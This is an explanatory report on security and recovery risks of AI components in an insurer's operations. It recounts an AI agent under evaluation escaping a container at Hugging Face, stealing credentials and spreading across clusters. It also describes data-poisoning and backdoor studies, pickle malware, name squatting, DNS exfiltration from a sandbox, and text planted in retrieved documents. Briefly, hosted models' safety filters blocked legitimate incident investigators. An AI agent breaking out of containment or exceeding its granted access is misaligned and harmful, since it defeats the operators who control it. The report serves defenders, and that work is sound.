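# Security and recovery risks of AI components in core operations: data pipelines, model repositories, vector databases and agentic workflows

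## What AI components add to an operation

Many organisations run part of their everyday work through artificial intelligence (AI) components: trained models, the data those models read, and the software that connects them to other systems. Insurers, for example, use them to read invoices and check claims. An attacker can tamper with any of these components. They can also break, and someone has to fix the broken component before the operation returns to normal.

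Many organisations use AI, but fewer depend on it. EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds already used generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. If a trial fails and staff can easily work without it, there is little to recover.

An AI dependency is an AI component, or a service that supplies one, that an operation needs to run as designed. A claims handler who asks a chatbot to polish a letter has no such dependency, because the letter would go out without it. The test is to ask what would stop or silently go wrong if the component were removed or altered.

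Removing an AI component is easier than replacing the work it did. The German insurer Allianz used fully automated processing for 49.7 per cent of its German pet insurance claims in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Without the models that check invoice dates and policy numbers, people would have to handle those claims, and there may not be enough people to do so. The US home insurer Hippo launched an AI claims workflow in September 2026 that should let its current staff handle 30 to 35 per cent more claims, according to Beinsure's *Home insurtech Hippo launches AI claims workflow to support 35% more volume* (2026). If Hippo filled that extra capacity and the workflow then failed, its staff would be unable to handle roughly a quarter of its claims.

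The missing component may belong to another company, and customers can then do nothing to speed up its repair. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, found its fault within fifteen minutes but took almost three hours to install the repair, by the timings in Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026).

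Alteration is harder to notice. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a bug lowered the quality of a small percentage of answers from one Claude model from 5 August to 4 September 2025, while the model kept responding. Anthropic wrote in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that it could hardly tell the first complaints from the normal variation in user feedback and opened an investigation only in late August.

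Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a similar problem in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces it to three changes in the software around the model. One change introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. The bug got past human and automated code review and several kinds of testing, and Anthropic needed over a week to find the cause. The model service had not changed, so a customer who monitored only the model would have found nothing wrong. These faults were accidental, and someone who tampers with a component has good reason to make the change harder to detect.

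### Four kinds of component

A data pipeline collects, converts and delivers data for training a model or for a model to use when answering. A typical pipeline fetches a file, extracts the text, splits it into passages and passes them on. Businesses have run similar software for decades, but the data now goes to a language model. A conventional database stores an odd sentence in a letter as inert text, whereas the same sentence may change a language model's answer.

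A model repository is a store from which people download trained models. A model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that are set during training, but the download may also include configuration files and program code. Some organisations keep an internal repository. Many start with a model from a public one such as Hugging Face, where the publisher may be a well-known laboratory or someone they have never heard of. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) counted 687,653 models on Hugging Face in January 2025 that had at least one download and one "like".

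A vector database stores embeddings, often with the original text, and finds the entries nearest to a query. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text or image, so that similar items lie close together. For example, "burst pipe under the sink" should be near "escape of water", though they share no words. A separate embedding model computes the numbers, which can be usefully compared only with numbers from the same model. Vector databases are usually used for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers from documents fetched for each question. The system embeds the question, the database returns the nearest passages, and the language model writes an answer with those passages in its input. Anyone who can change the documents can therefore change the answers without changing the model's weights. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and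 insurance* (2026) reports that 38 per cent of surveyed insurers use RAG.

In an agentic workflow, a model chooses steps and carries them out through tools, accounts and other software. The model and the software that carries out its choices together form an agent. A tool connection is the interface through which the agent operates another program, for instance to search policy records or update a claim. To use it, the agent needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, that identifies the agent to the other program and determines what it may do there. DLA Piper notes that only 84 of the 957 uses in the EIOPA survey were agentic, mostly at an early stage.

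Some are in daily use, though. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes an Australian system, launched in July 2025, in which seven agents process small claims for food spoiled in power cuts. They check the cover, the weather and signs of fraud, among other things, and the last one writes a summary for a human, who makes the payment decision. That person is a safeguard, but sees mainly what the agents have written.

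### Measures of failure and recovery

Security engineers usually sort harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read the information. Integrity means that nobody has changed data or software without authority. Availability means that the system works when people need it. At an insurer, a leak of medical reports is a loss of confidentiality, a sentence planted in the claims guidelines is a loss of integrity, and an outage at the model provider is a loss of availability. With AI components, a loss of integrity can look like normal service because the system still answers fluently and on time.

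Two further terms describe how much disruption an organisation will accept. The recovery time objective is the total time that a system's components can spend in recovery before the organisation's work suffers, according to Ohio State University, which quotes the US standards agency NIST. The recovery point objective is how much recent data the organisation can tolerate losing. NIST's *RPO* defines it as the "point in time to which data must be recovered after an outage".

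Suppose an insurer wants its claims system restored within four hours of a failure, with no more than fifteen minutes of records lost. If the system fails at 10:00, staff should be working again by 14:00, with records complete up to at least 9:45. The insurer might accept a day-old copy of its policy library because it rarely changes.

Both objectives depend on knowing when a failure started, which the insurer doesn't know when the fault is silent. If an altered model has been misreading claims for a month, the insurer can restore service within four hours from records only fifteen minutes old, but those records will already be wrong.

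### The claims desk

An imaginary insurer's claims desk shows how the components fit together. Claims handlers and one AI agent share the work, and both rely on a store of policy wordings, internal guidelines and whatever claimants send in. An ingestion pipeline, a data pipeline that prepares documents for search, converts those files to text. An embedding model, downloaded from a public repository and run on the insurer's own machines, turns the text into embeddings, and a vector database stores them.

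The language model runs at an outside provider. Requests reach it through a model gateway, which is software that passes an organisation's requests to one or more model providers and holds the keys to them. The agent can also write to the claims system, the ordinary database of claims and payments, where it can fill in fields, change a claim's status and enter a proposed payment, which a handler then approves.

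The AI components depend on three services that contain no AI. The identity service establishes who or what is making a request, secrets storage holds the credentials, and the logs record what happened.

A claimant with a burst pipe now sends in a letter and a plumber's invoice.

| Step | What happens | What enters from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload | The claimant's files arrive in the document store. | Data: the claimant controls the wording and the file itself. |
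| 2. Conversion | The pipeline extracts the text and cuts it into passages. | Code: the pipeline runs open-source converters that other people wrote. |
| 3. Embedding | The embedding model turns each passage into numbers, and the vector database stores them. | Code and data: the model's files, and the library that loads them, came from the internet. |
| 4. Retrieval | The agent looks for rules on burst pipes, and the database returns the nearest passages. | Data: a passage from the claimant's letter can turn up beside the insurer's own guidelines. |
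| 5. Model call | The gateway sends the passages to the hosted model, which returns a next step. | A decision: it comes from a model that the provider runs and can change. |
| 6. Action | The agent uses its credential to update the claim and enter a proposed payment. | Nothing new, but earlier inputs now affect a business record. |
| 7. Approval | A handler reads the agent's summary and approves or refuses. | Nothing new, although the hosted model wrote the summary. |

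The claimant's letter enters the table as a file that the insurer would treat with suspicion. By step 4 it is one passage among several, and there may be no sign of where it came from.

The effects of removing or altering a component differ across the desk. If the gateway fails, the agent stops at once and handlers continue by hand, more slowly. If somebody swaps the embedding model for a slightly different one, the desk keeps running, but searches return less relevant passages and the agent proposes payments based on the wrong clause. Losing the logs would not delay any claims that day, but the insurer could no longer establish what the agent had done. Secrets storage contains no AI, but the gateway needs the keys it holds to reach the model provider. This makes secrets storage a recovery dependency, meaning something that must be available and trustworthy before the insurer can restore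 the desk.

### The joint guidance of March 2026

Governments have started to advise on these components. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published *Artificial intelligence and machine learning: Supply chain risks and mitigations* in October 2025 and updated it on 5 March 2026. Agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States joined in its release.

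The agencies divide the AI supply chain into five parts. Data risks include poor or biased data, poisoning (deliberately altering data so that a system later behaves as the attacker wants) and the exposure of training data. Model risks include malicious code in saved model files, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, and inputs that attackers design to fool it. Software risks include vulnerable libraries and packages with deceptively similar names. The agencies cite a 2024 case in which a compromised AI library installed cryptocurrency-mining malware on users' machines. Infrastructure and hardware risks include those in the drivers and firmware of specialised AI chips. Third-party service risks include weaknesses that a supplier passes on to its customers.

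Developers' reports support treating models and data as more than ordinary software. Nguyen and colleagues used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security discussions on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, then analysed a sample of 753 by hand. They identified 32 kinds of issue and 24 kinds of solution, and found that fixes for problems with models and data were scarce and often indirect. Developers also often solved a problem in one area with a change in another, which complicates any scheme that assigns each part its own risks and remedies. The sample comes from open-source projects, so the findings apply more to building AI software than to running an operation such as a claims desk.

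Most of the claims desk fits the five parts. Claimants' letters are data, the embedding model is a model, the converters are software and the hosted model is a third-party service, but the agent fits badly. The agencies mention agents once, saying that they may have security concerns of their own, and refer readers to specialist advice. They also recommend giving software only the permissions it needs. This is sound for an agent too, but they do not explain what it means for a program whose next step depends on a model's output.

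Six agencies addressed agents separately in *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the New Zealand National Cyber Security Centre (2026) published on 1 May. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's version warns that every component of an agentic system widens its attack surface, which is all the points at which an outsider can put something into the system, take something out or change how it behaves. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that reads claimants' documents and enters proposed payments is hard to reconcile with that advice.

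Both documents give little guidance on recovery. In March the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners asked for an incident response plan, continuity requirements in supplier contracts and an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what makes up an AI system. The centre's joint guidance from May adds tested procedures for recovering from a compromise and a way to roll an agent back to known-good behaviour. Neither document sets out the order in which components should be restored, or what an organisation should check before it starts the next one. An insurer that followed all of this advice would still have to work out whether to reconnect the agent before or after rebuilding the vector database.

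## Data pipelines: incoming data that runs code or changes behaviour

A data pipeline opens files from people outside the organisation's control, usually before anyone has looked at them. Its attack surface includes every upload form, mailbox, web address and purchased dataset that feeds it, and every program that opens a file. At the claims desk, a claimant can send an attachment at midnight, and the converter will process it before a handler arrives in the morning.

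"Bad data" can cause several problems, each of which does different damage and needs a different repair. A file may make the processing software run the sender's code. Poisoned training data may train a model to behave as an attacker wants. Legitimate data may also slowly stop matching the world, which engineers call drift.

| Problem | Example at an insurer | Damage that remains once the data is gone | Usual repair |
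|---|---|---|---|
| Data that runs code | An attachment takes control of the converter. | Stolen credentials and anything the intruder installed | Rebuild the machines and replace the credentials |
| Poisoning | A fraud model learns from past claims that include planted letters. | The model's altered weights | Return to an earlier model, or retrain without the letters |
| Drift | Plumbers raise their prices, and a model trained on old invoices flags normal bills. | None, since the data was honest | Retrain on recent invoices |

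Malicious code in saved model files and text planted in stored documents are separate problems.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that people upload. In July 2026, a malicious dataset gave an intruder control of one of those servers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* confirms that the intruder was an AI agent running on OpenAI models under evaluation. Most of the facts come from two Hugging Face publications, *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) and a longer timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026).

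The intruder used the dataset to exploit two flaws in one data loader, a program that reads a dataset according to settings supplied with it. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's account of both. The first involved HDF5, a file format for large scientific datasets. An HDF5 file can point to data stored in another file, which the loader will then read. The intruder's file pointed to files on the server itself, so the loader returned those as though they were part of the dataset. They included the server's environment settings, which held passwords and access tokens, and the source code of the processing software.

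The second flaw was that the loader passed the dataset's settings through a template engine. Template engines fill in blanks in text, but they can also evaluate expressions, much as a spreadsheet evaluates a formula. The intruder's settings included an expression that ran a program, and from then on the intruder could run anything on that server.

Both flaws let an attacker use a convenience feature of the file format to attack the loader, even if the loader contained no model. Hugging Face had already blocked one similar method. According to the security company Elastic, the intruder first tried to make the loader fetch credentials from the cloud provider's internal information service, but failed because the loader accepted only approved web addresses. That restriction did not cover files on the server's own disk.

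The compromised program, or worker, ran in a container, which is meant to isolate a program from the rest of the machine. The machine belonged to a cluster, a group of computers that share work and are managed by software called Kubernetes. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026), a post about the timeline of the same title, describes how the agent broke out of a container and stole a token that identified a service to the cluster. With access to the underlying machine, the agent collected more cloud and cluster credentials and moved into several other internal clusters. It also reached the internal network and the systems that manage Hugging Face's source code.

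Excessive permissions made the spread much easier. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* quotes Hugging Face's admission that "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere", meaning that whoever held it could administer every cluster. Delinea has an interest in this lesson because it sells software for managing such access, but the quoted words are from Hugging Face, the victim. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also concludes that the intruder relied mainly on service credentials once it could run code, and calls the techniques mundane.

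The speed was less ordinary. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show 7,677 on Saturday 11 July, when the agent was spreading through the clusters, and 3,892 on Sunday. Almost two-thirds of the actions therefore took place over the weekend.

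Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts and credits this system with connecting the signals that exposed the intruder. The response was still slow. Delinea notes that the detection software linked the alerts correctly but failed to escalate them. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### What the intruder touched, and how Hugging Face recovered

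On 16 July Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several service credentials, and was still working out whether customers were affected. By 27 July it had found that the only customer content the intruder had opened was five datasets, which appeared to contain challenges and solutions from the test the agent was taking. The intruder had also read operational records of search queries. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that later edits corrected the length of the intrusion and the description of the datasets.

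The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users host on the site. It also verified that its published packages and container images, the templates for containers, were clean. The verification gives more assurance than the search for tampering, because a search can miss things. An insurer that had downloaded an embedding model that weekend could have found out whether the model had been altered by comparing the files with a copy from before 9 July, if it had kept one.

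Hugging Face closed both flaws, removed the intruder's access and rebuilt the machines it knew were compromised. Rob T. Lee of SANS, a security training institute, writes that the team rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The agent had scattered code from its test across the systems, and responders could not distinguish that code from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-authored, lists mass replacement of credentials and immutable infrastructure among the measures that worked. With immutable infrastructure, engineers replace a faulty machine from a fixed image instead of trying to repair it.

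This meant the responders did not have to explain every suspicious file. In a press release about the post-mortem, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) recommends rebuilding from known-good images rather than reconstructing steps that an agent may have hallucinated. Rebuilding works only if the images are clean. If the intruder had altered them, Hugging Face would have reinstalled those changes on a third of its machines. Any organisation that plans to rebuild therefore needs clean images and a way to show that they are clean.

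The credentials took longer to deal with. Hugging Face revoked and replaced those it knew the intruder had reached, then began replacing others as a precaution. It also advised all users to replace their access tokens and check recent account activity. Customers who followed this advice needed to know which of their programs used a Hugging Face token, because any pipeline they overlooked would have stopped working.

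Hugging Face first tried to analyse the record of the intruder's actions with leading language models from commercial providers. This involved submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because an investigator's request looks much like an attacker's. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. The company estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. According to the timeline, GLM-5.2 helped decode most of the programs that the agent had disguised. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another company.

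Hugging Face does not see this as an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it has given the providers feedback. Providers could make exceptions for people investigating an attack, but Lee argues that this would not replace having a model the organisation has already tested. The SANS Internet Storm Center recommends trying the chosen model on real malicious files before an incident. An insurer would also need suitable hardware. Hugging Face already had it because running models is its business, but a firm that uses only outside providers' models through a gateway would have to rent or reserve hardware in advance.

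### Poisoned training data

Poisoning can work even when the loader has no flaw, because the harm comes from what the model learns from the data. Attackers may plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Ordinary tests tend to miss the backdoor because they do not contain the trigger.

Outsiders have several ways to get material into training data. Joint guidance on AI data security from American, Australian, New Zealand and British agencies describes two of them (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). Some large datasets are lists of web addresses for data that stays on other people's sites. When a site's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and change what the address returns. The agencies estimate that an attacker can often buy enough of a dataset to poison it effectively for about $1,000, and in one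 case for $60. The other method exploits Wikipedia's twice-monthly snapshots. An attacker who knows when the next snapshot is due can edit pages just beforehand, so that it captures the edits before volunteers undo them. The agencies cite an analysis that estimated up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia was vulnerable to this.

Whether such methods matter depends on how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, for example 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more data, so under that assumption an attacker would have to plant more documents to poison them, and their size would offer some protection.

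Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). The main runs used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of text per parameter, and extra runs gave the two smaller sizes half or double that amount. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training text and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

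Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers gave the model fresh text with and without the trigger and measured the perplexity, or unpredictability, of what it wrote. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed.

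The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table compares this total with the number an attacker would need if success depended on controlling 0.1 per cent of the data.

| Model size | Training data | Documents needed to reach 0.1 per cent | Share made up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | about 7,100 | 0.0035 per cent |
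| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | about 155,000 | 0.00016 per cent |

The attacker's work grows about twentyfold between the two models under the percentage rule but stays the same under the fixed count, and the larger dataset offers more places to plant the documents. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poison in a larger dataset. They also suggest that a model must go through a certain number of separate training updates containing poison before the attack works. In some further tests, the attacker needed more poisoned examples overall when many were packed into the same update.

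Because the attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents, filtering out most of them may not stop it. If a filter removes nine in ten, the attacker can plant 2,500 to leave 250 in place, and 2,500 is still a small number for the web. Filtering would stop the attack only if it caught nearly all the poisoned documents or if the attacker could not plant many.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share when the researchers taught a partly trained model of 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German at a trigger. They then looked at fine-tuning, in which someone trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In these tests, the poisoned examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

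The fine-tuning result is more relevant to an insurer, which will probably never train a large model from scratch but may well fine-tune one on past claims. Claimants wrote much of that material, so an organised group could submit a few hundred genuine-looking claims that share an odd phrase. The group would also need the insurer to pay or label those claims in the way it wanted. Souly and colleagues say that less research has examined whether attackers could poison fine-tuning data in practice than whether they could poison the public web.

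### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Before releasing a language model, developers train it further to make it helpful and to have it refuse dangerous requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive this training. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that varied with how they had planted it. A backdoor that makes an agent take a specific harmful action might also need more examples than one that produces gibberish, which is easy to teach.

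*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) tested whether backdoors planted during a model's initial training survived three further stages of clean training. One of the two designs of poisoned document produced a backdoor that persisted in the finished agent, in models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The other design produced a much weaker backdoor. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the attacker's output in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. Right after the initial training, the backdoor rarely appeared even with the trigger, because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which the backdoor would later work. A developer who tested for it only at that stage could have concluded that the model was clean.

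These results make persistence more plausible but do not extend the finding about 250 documents. The poison made up 0.1 per cent of the training data, over 600 times its share in the 13-billion-parameter experiment. The success measure also favoured the attacker by counting an attack as successful if one of 32 attempts worked.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) measured how well training on clean data removes a backdoor. The researchers planted the backdoor using 2,500 poisoned and 2,500 clean records of an agent at work, then trained the models on 5,000 clean records of solved programming tasks. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the attack's success rate fell from 100 to 40 per cent. After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, it was 44 per cent. For a backdoor designed to persist, the final rate was 81 per cent.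 Further training on clean data is therefore an unreliable repair. An organisation that knows when the poisoning happened would do better to restore a model from before that date.

### Drift

Drift can cause errors without an attacker. For example, a fraud model may have learned that a burst-pipe repair costs between £200 and £400. If plumbers raise their prices, the model will start to flag honest invoices even though nobody has changed the model or tampered with the data. The May 2025 guidance divides an AI system's life into six stages. It lists drift as a risk in the last two, deployment and operation, and maliciously modified data as a risk from the collection stage onwards.

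Measuring average accuracy is a reasonable way to find drift, because the errors spread across ordinary cases, but it can easily miss a backdoor. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, poisoned models did about as well as unpoisoned ones on standard language tests. Poisoning without a trigger is harder to tell from drift, since it can also cause a gradual rise in errors, so investigators have to look at where the new data came from. Drift is more likely if the errors follow a price rise across the whole trade, while errors that begin with documents from a few senders suggest tampering.

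Confusing poisoning with drift can make matters worse. The usual fix for drift is to retrain on recent data, but after a poisoning attack that data may include the planted documents. Returning to last year's model removes the effects of recent poisoning, but the model then relies on last year's prices. Each retraining also gives an attacker another opportunity, so an insurer that updates its fraud model every month has to check the new data every month.

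### What a matching checksum proves

A checksum is a short code that a program computes from a file. Security engineers use cryptographic hashes, a kind of checksum for which even a tiny change to the file produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same code. The May 2025 guidance recommends hashes for datasets in storage and in transit. A matching checksum means the data is safe only if several assumptions also hold.

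Checking a file against its expected hash is reliable only if that hash is genuine. If the hash is on the same web page as the file, an attacker who can replace the file can replace the hash too. A digital signature helps because anyone can check it, but only someone with the publisher's private key can produce it. This protection depends on the publisher having kept the key secret.

Checking a hash also assumes that the hash covers everything the pipeline will read. A list of web addresses can stay the same while the pages themselves change completely, so the agencies want curators to record a hash for each item and downloaders to discard anything that fails the check. Similarly, with the HDF5 flaw at Hugging Face, the dataset file could have matched its hash and the loader would still have fetched the contents of other files on the server. At the claims desk, a hash of a claimant's PDF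 does not cover the text that the converter extracts from it.

The argument also assumes that the original was harmless. If an attacker edits Wikipedia minutes before a snapshot, the official snapshot contains the edit and the checksum matches on every copy. A dataset published with 250 poisoned documents in it also passes the check. The malicious dataset at Hugging Face would have passed too, because the file that arrived was the one the intruder had sent.

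Even harmless data may no longer suit the task. A five-year-old file of repair prices can match its checksum, but a model trained on it will assess today's invoices incorrectly.

A match shows that the file is identical to the one for which someone recorded the code. The check can therefore catch damage in storage and content replaced at an expired web address. After an incident, an insurer can also compare its current policy library with the codes from the last day it trusted the contents. This comparison shows only whether the files have changed since then, unless someone had examined the contents by that day.

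### Lineage records, quarantine and isolated processing

A lineage record shows where data came from and what happened to it on the way. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend keeping these records in a signed, append-only ledger. Whoever changes the data signs the new version, and the old version stays on record. Before each training run, the organisation checks the database's certificate and abandons the run if the check fails.

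Lineage is most valuable in recovery. If the claims desk discovers a malicious attachment, staff with good lineage records can find every passage and embedding derived from it and every training run that used it. Without those records, the insurer may have to discard everything it has processed since the earliest possible date of the attack.

The records show the history of data but not its quality, so a planted document from an ordinary claimant will have a complete and accurate lineage. An intruder with stolen credentials can also make changes in the name of a legitimate service, and the ledger will attribute them to that service. An insurer may also have to delete a claimant's documents, which is hard to reconcile with a ledger that keeps everything. The agencies acknowledge that organisations may need to delete older material.

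The agencies want developers of large models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, but a developer can truthfully certify this even if the training data contains poisoned data that nobody has found.

Quarantine means holding new data in separate storage until it passes certain checks. The agencies advise organisations to examine a dataset before taking it in and to sign it at that point. One worthwhile check is for live credentials. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) reports finding 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets. Ayrey's company sells a scanner for this purpose, but the finding is still a good reason to check, since an organisation that copies such a dataset may be storing credentials for someone else's systems.

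Waiting before using new data has some value in itself, because it gives volunteers time to correct a malicious edit and researchers time to report a bad dataset. A training set can be held for weeks, but a claimant whose ceiling is leaking needs a quick response, so the desk will have to release most letters after brief automatic checks. The scanner also has to open each file to inspect it, and a malicious file may exploit a flaw in the scanner just as it would in the converter.

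For that reason, the scanner and the converter both need isolation. Each file gets a temporary environment with no stored credentials, no access to the internal network and only the files the job requires, and the system destroys the environment afterwards. The Hugging Face worker had passwords and tokens in its settings, so reading a few local files was enough to obtain them. An intruder who takes over the claims desk's converter gains little if it can only receive a file and return text, but gets the keys to the vector database and the model gateway if they are stored there too.

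Isolation can fail, as it did when the agent at Hugging Face broke out of a container. Blocking ordinary internet traffic may also leave other channels open. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, researchers at the security company Check Point got data out of the environment where ChatGPT runs code. The environment blocked web connections but allowed DNS queries, which look up a website's numerical address, and the researchers hid messages in those queries. OpenAI fixed the problem in February 2026, and there was no sign that anyone had abused it.

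Even perfect isolation protects only against files that attack the software. If a claimant writes a false version of the insurer's flood rules into a letter, the converter will still deliver it to the vector database word for word, because its job is to pass on the text.

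## Model repositories and the software that loads models

Models and the software that runs them enter an insurer's systems because an employee chose to download them. They usually get far more access than a claimant's letter, which arrives unsolicited and which the insurer can process in isolation.

A model repository may be a public hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can publish, or an internal registry, which holds only models that the organisation has approved. A software package index distributes programs. The main one for Python, the language of most AI software, is the Python Package Index (PyPI). People who install a package expect it to run code, but many don't realise that loading a model can often do the same.

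### Integrity, authenticity and safety

A download has integrity if nobody has changed the file since its publisher released it. It has authenticity if it comes from its stated publisher. It is safe if using it does no harm. A download can have any one of these properties without the other two, and it can have both integrity and authenticity and still be unsafe.

| Download | Unchanged | From the named publisher | Harmless |
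|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious model from an impostor's account, with a matching checksum | Yes | No | No |
| A well-known laboratory's model that a disk fault has damaged, so that it misreads invoices | No | Yes | No |
| A volunteer's harmless conversion of that model, uploaded under the laboratory's name | No | No | Yes |
| Version 1.107.0 of the LiteLLM gateway, which the project's own release system built and signed with malware inside | Yes | Yes | No |

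As with datasets, a checksum verifies a model file's integrity, and a signature also verifies its authenticity. Neither shows whether the file is safe, so someone has to examine what it does.

### How a downloaded model does harm

Many model files use pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can call almost any function on the computer, including one that starts another program. If an attacker adds such an instruction, it runs when the user loads the file, before the model is used.

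In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files connected to an outside server and gave whoever controlled it remote access to the user's machine. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged them. The uploader had compressed the files in an unusual format that the scanner could not open, and the pickle data broke off with an error partway through, which the scanner could not handle either. Python follows pickle instructions in order, so the malicious ones at the start would run before Python reached the error. PyTorch, the library for which the models were made, could not open the unusual format by default, and ReversingLabs thought the models were more likely a trial than a working attack. The lack of a warning does not show that a file is safe if the scanner could not read it, so an organisation should reject such files.

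Some models need code that the standard loading library lacks. The publisher puts this code in the repository, and the library runs it only with the user's permission. That permission covers whatever code the repository contains when the user's program loads the model. If the program fetches the latest version whenever it starts, anyone who takes over the publisher's account can replace harmless code with malware, and the program will run it without new permission.

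Attackers also imitate names. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated this by uploading an altered copy of a model from the research group EleutherAI under the name "EleuterAI". A fake "privacy-filter" repository in May 2026 also used its name to appear genuine. Even a correctly spelled name can lead to the wrong publisher. If a publisher deletes an account, someone else may be able to register the same name and supply their own version to every program that still requests the old model. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this in 2025 against the model catalogues of large cloud companies. Attackers can poison a dataset in the same way by buying an expired web address.

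Mithril's altered model contained no malicious code. The company had edited the weights so that the model gave a false answer about the first moon landing and otherwise behaved normally. Whoever publishes a model controls all its weights and training data, so a malicious publisher can plant a backdoor without slipping documents into anyone else's dataset. At the claims desk, a backdoored embedding model could place any letter containing a certain odd phrase close to the most generous payment rule. File scanners would miss the backdoor because they look for dangerous instructions, and the model contains none. Fine-tuning the model on clean documents might not remove the backdoor.

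Counts of suspicious uploads are hard to interpret. The security company Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, reported in April 2025 that it had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories. It flagged about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, or roughly one flagged model for every 27 repositories. The number of deliberately malicious models was probably much smaller, because many file features that can run code have innocent uses. However, the scans would have missed backdoored weights and files that the scanner could not read.

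### Do weights-only formats make models safe?

The usual defense against malicious pickle files is a format that can hold only weights, and the best known is Hugging Face's safetensors. A safetensors file starts with a short description of each block of numbers, including its name, dimensions and position in the file, followed by the numbers themselves. The format has no instruction for calling a function. Supporters argue that a model in this format cannot run code and is therefore safe to download.

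Accepting only weights from a model file prevents the file from running code only if the loading software is sound. PyTorch has a setting that reads pickle files but is supposed to accept only weights. In April 2025, its developers disclosed that a specially made file could run code in older versions even with this setting on. The flaw was in the restricted reader for pickle, which is a complicated format. Safetensors is much simpler and gives an attacker fewer ways to exploit the software that reads it, though any program that reads files can contain mistakes.

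The safetensors format also covers only one file in the download. A repository can store its weights in that format and still include code for the user to run. It may also include a template that formats each conversation for the model, and an attacker can hide instructions in that template.

A model download that contains only numbers, and so cannot run code, can still be unsafe, because a backdoor can be stored in those numbers. An insurer should still insist on weights-only formats, because they block the easiest attack with almost no downside. Opening a file in such a format is unlikely to give someone control of the machine, but the format provides no evidence that the model's answers are reliable or that the packages that load the model and carry requests to it are safe.

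### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source model gateway, published as a Python package and as a container image. Programs send it requests in a single format, and it translates them for OpenAI, Anthropic or another provider. Users install the package 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026).

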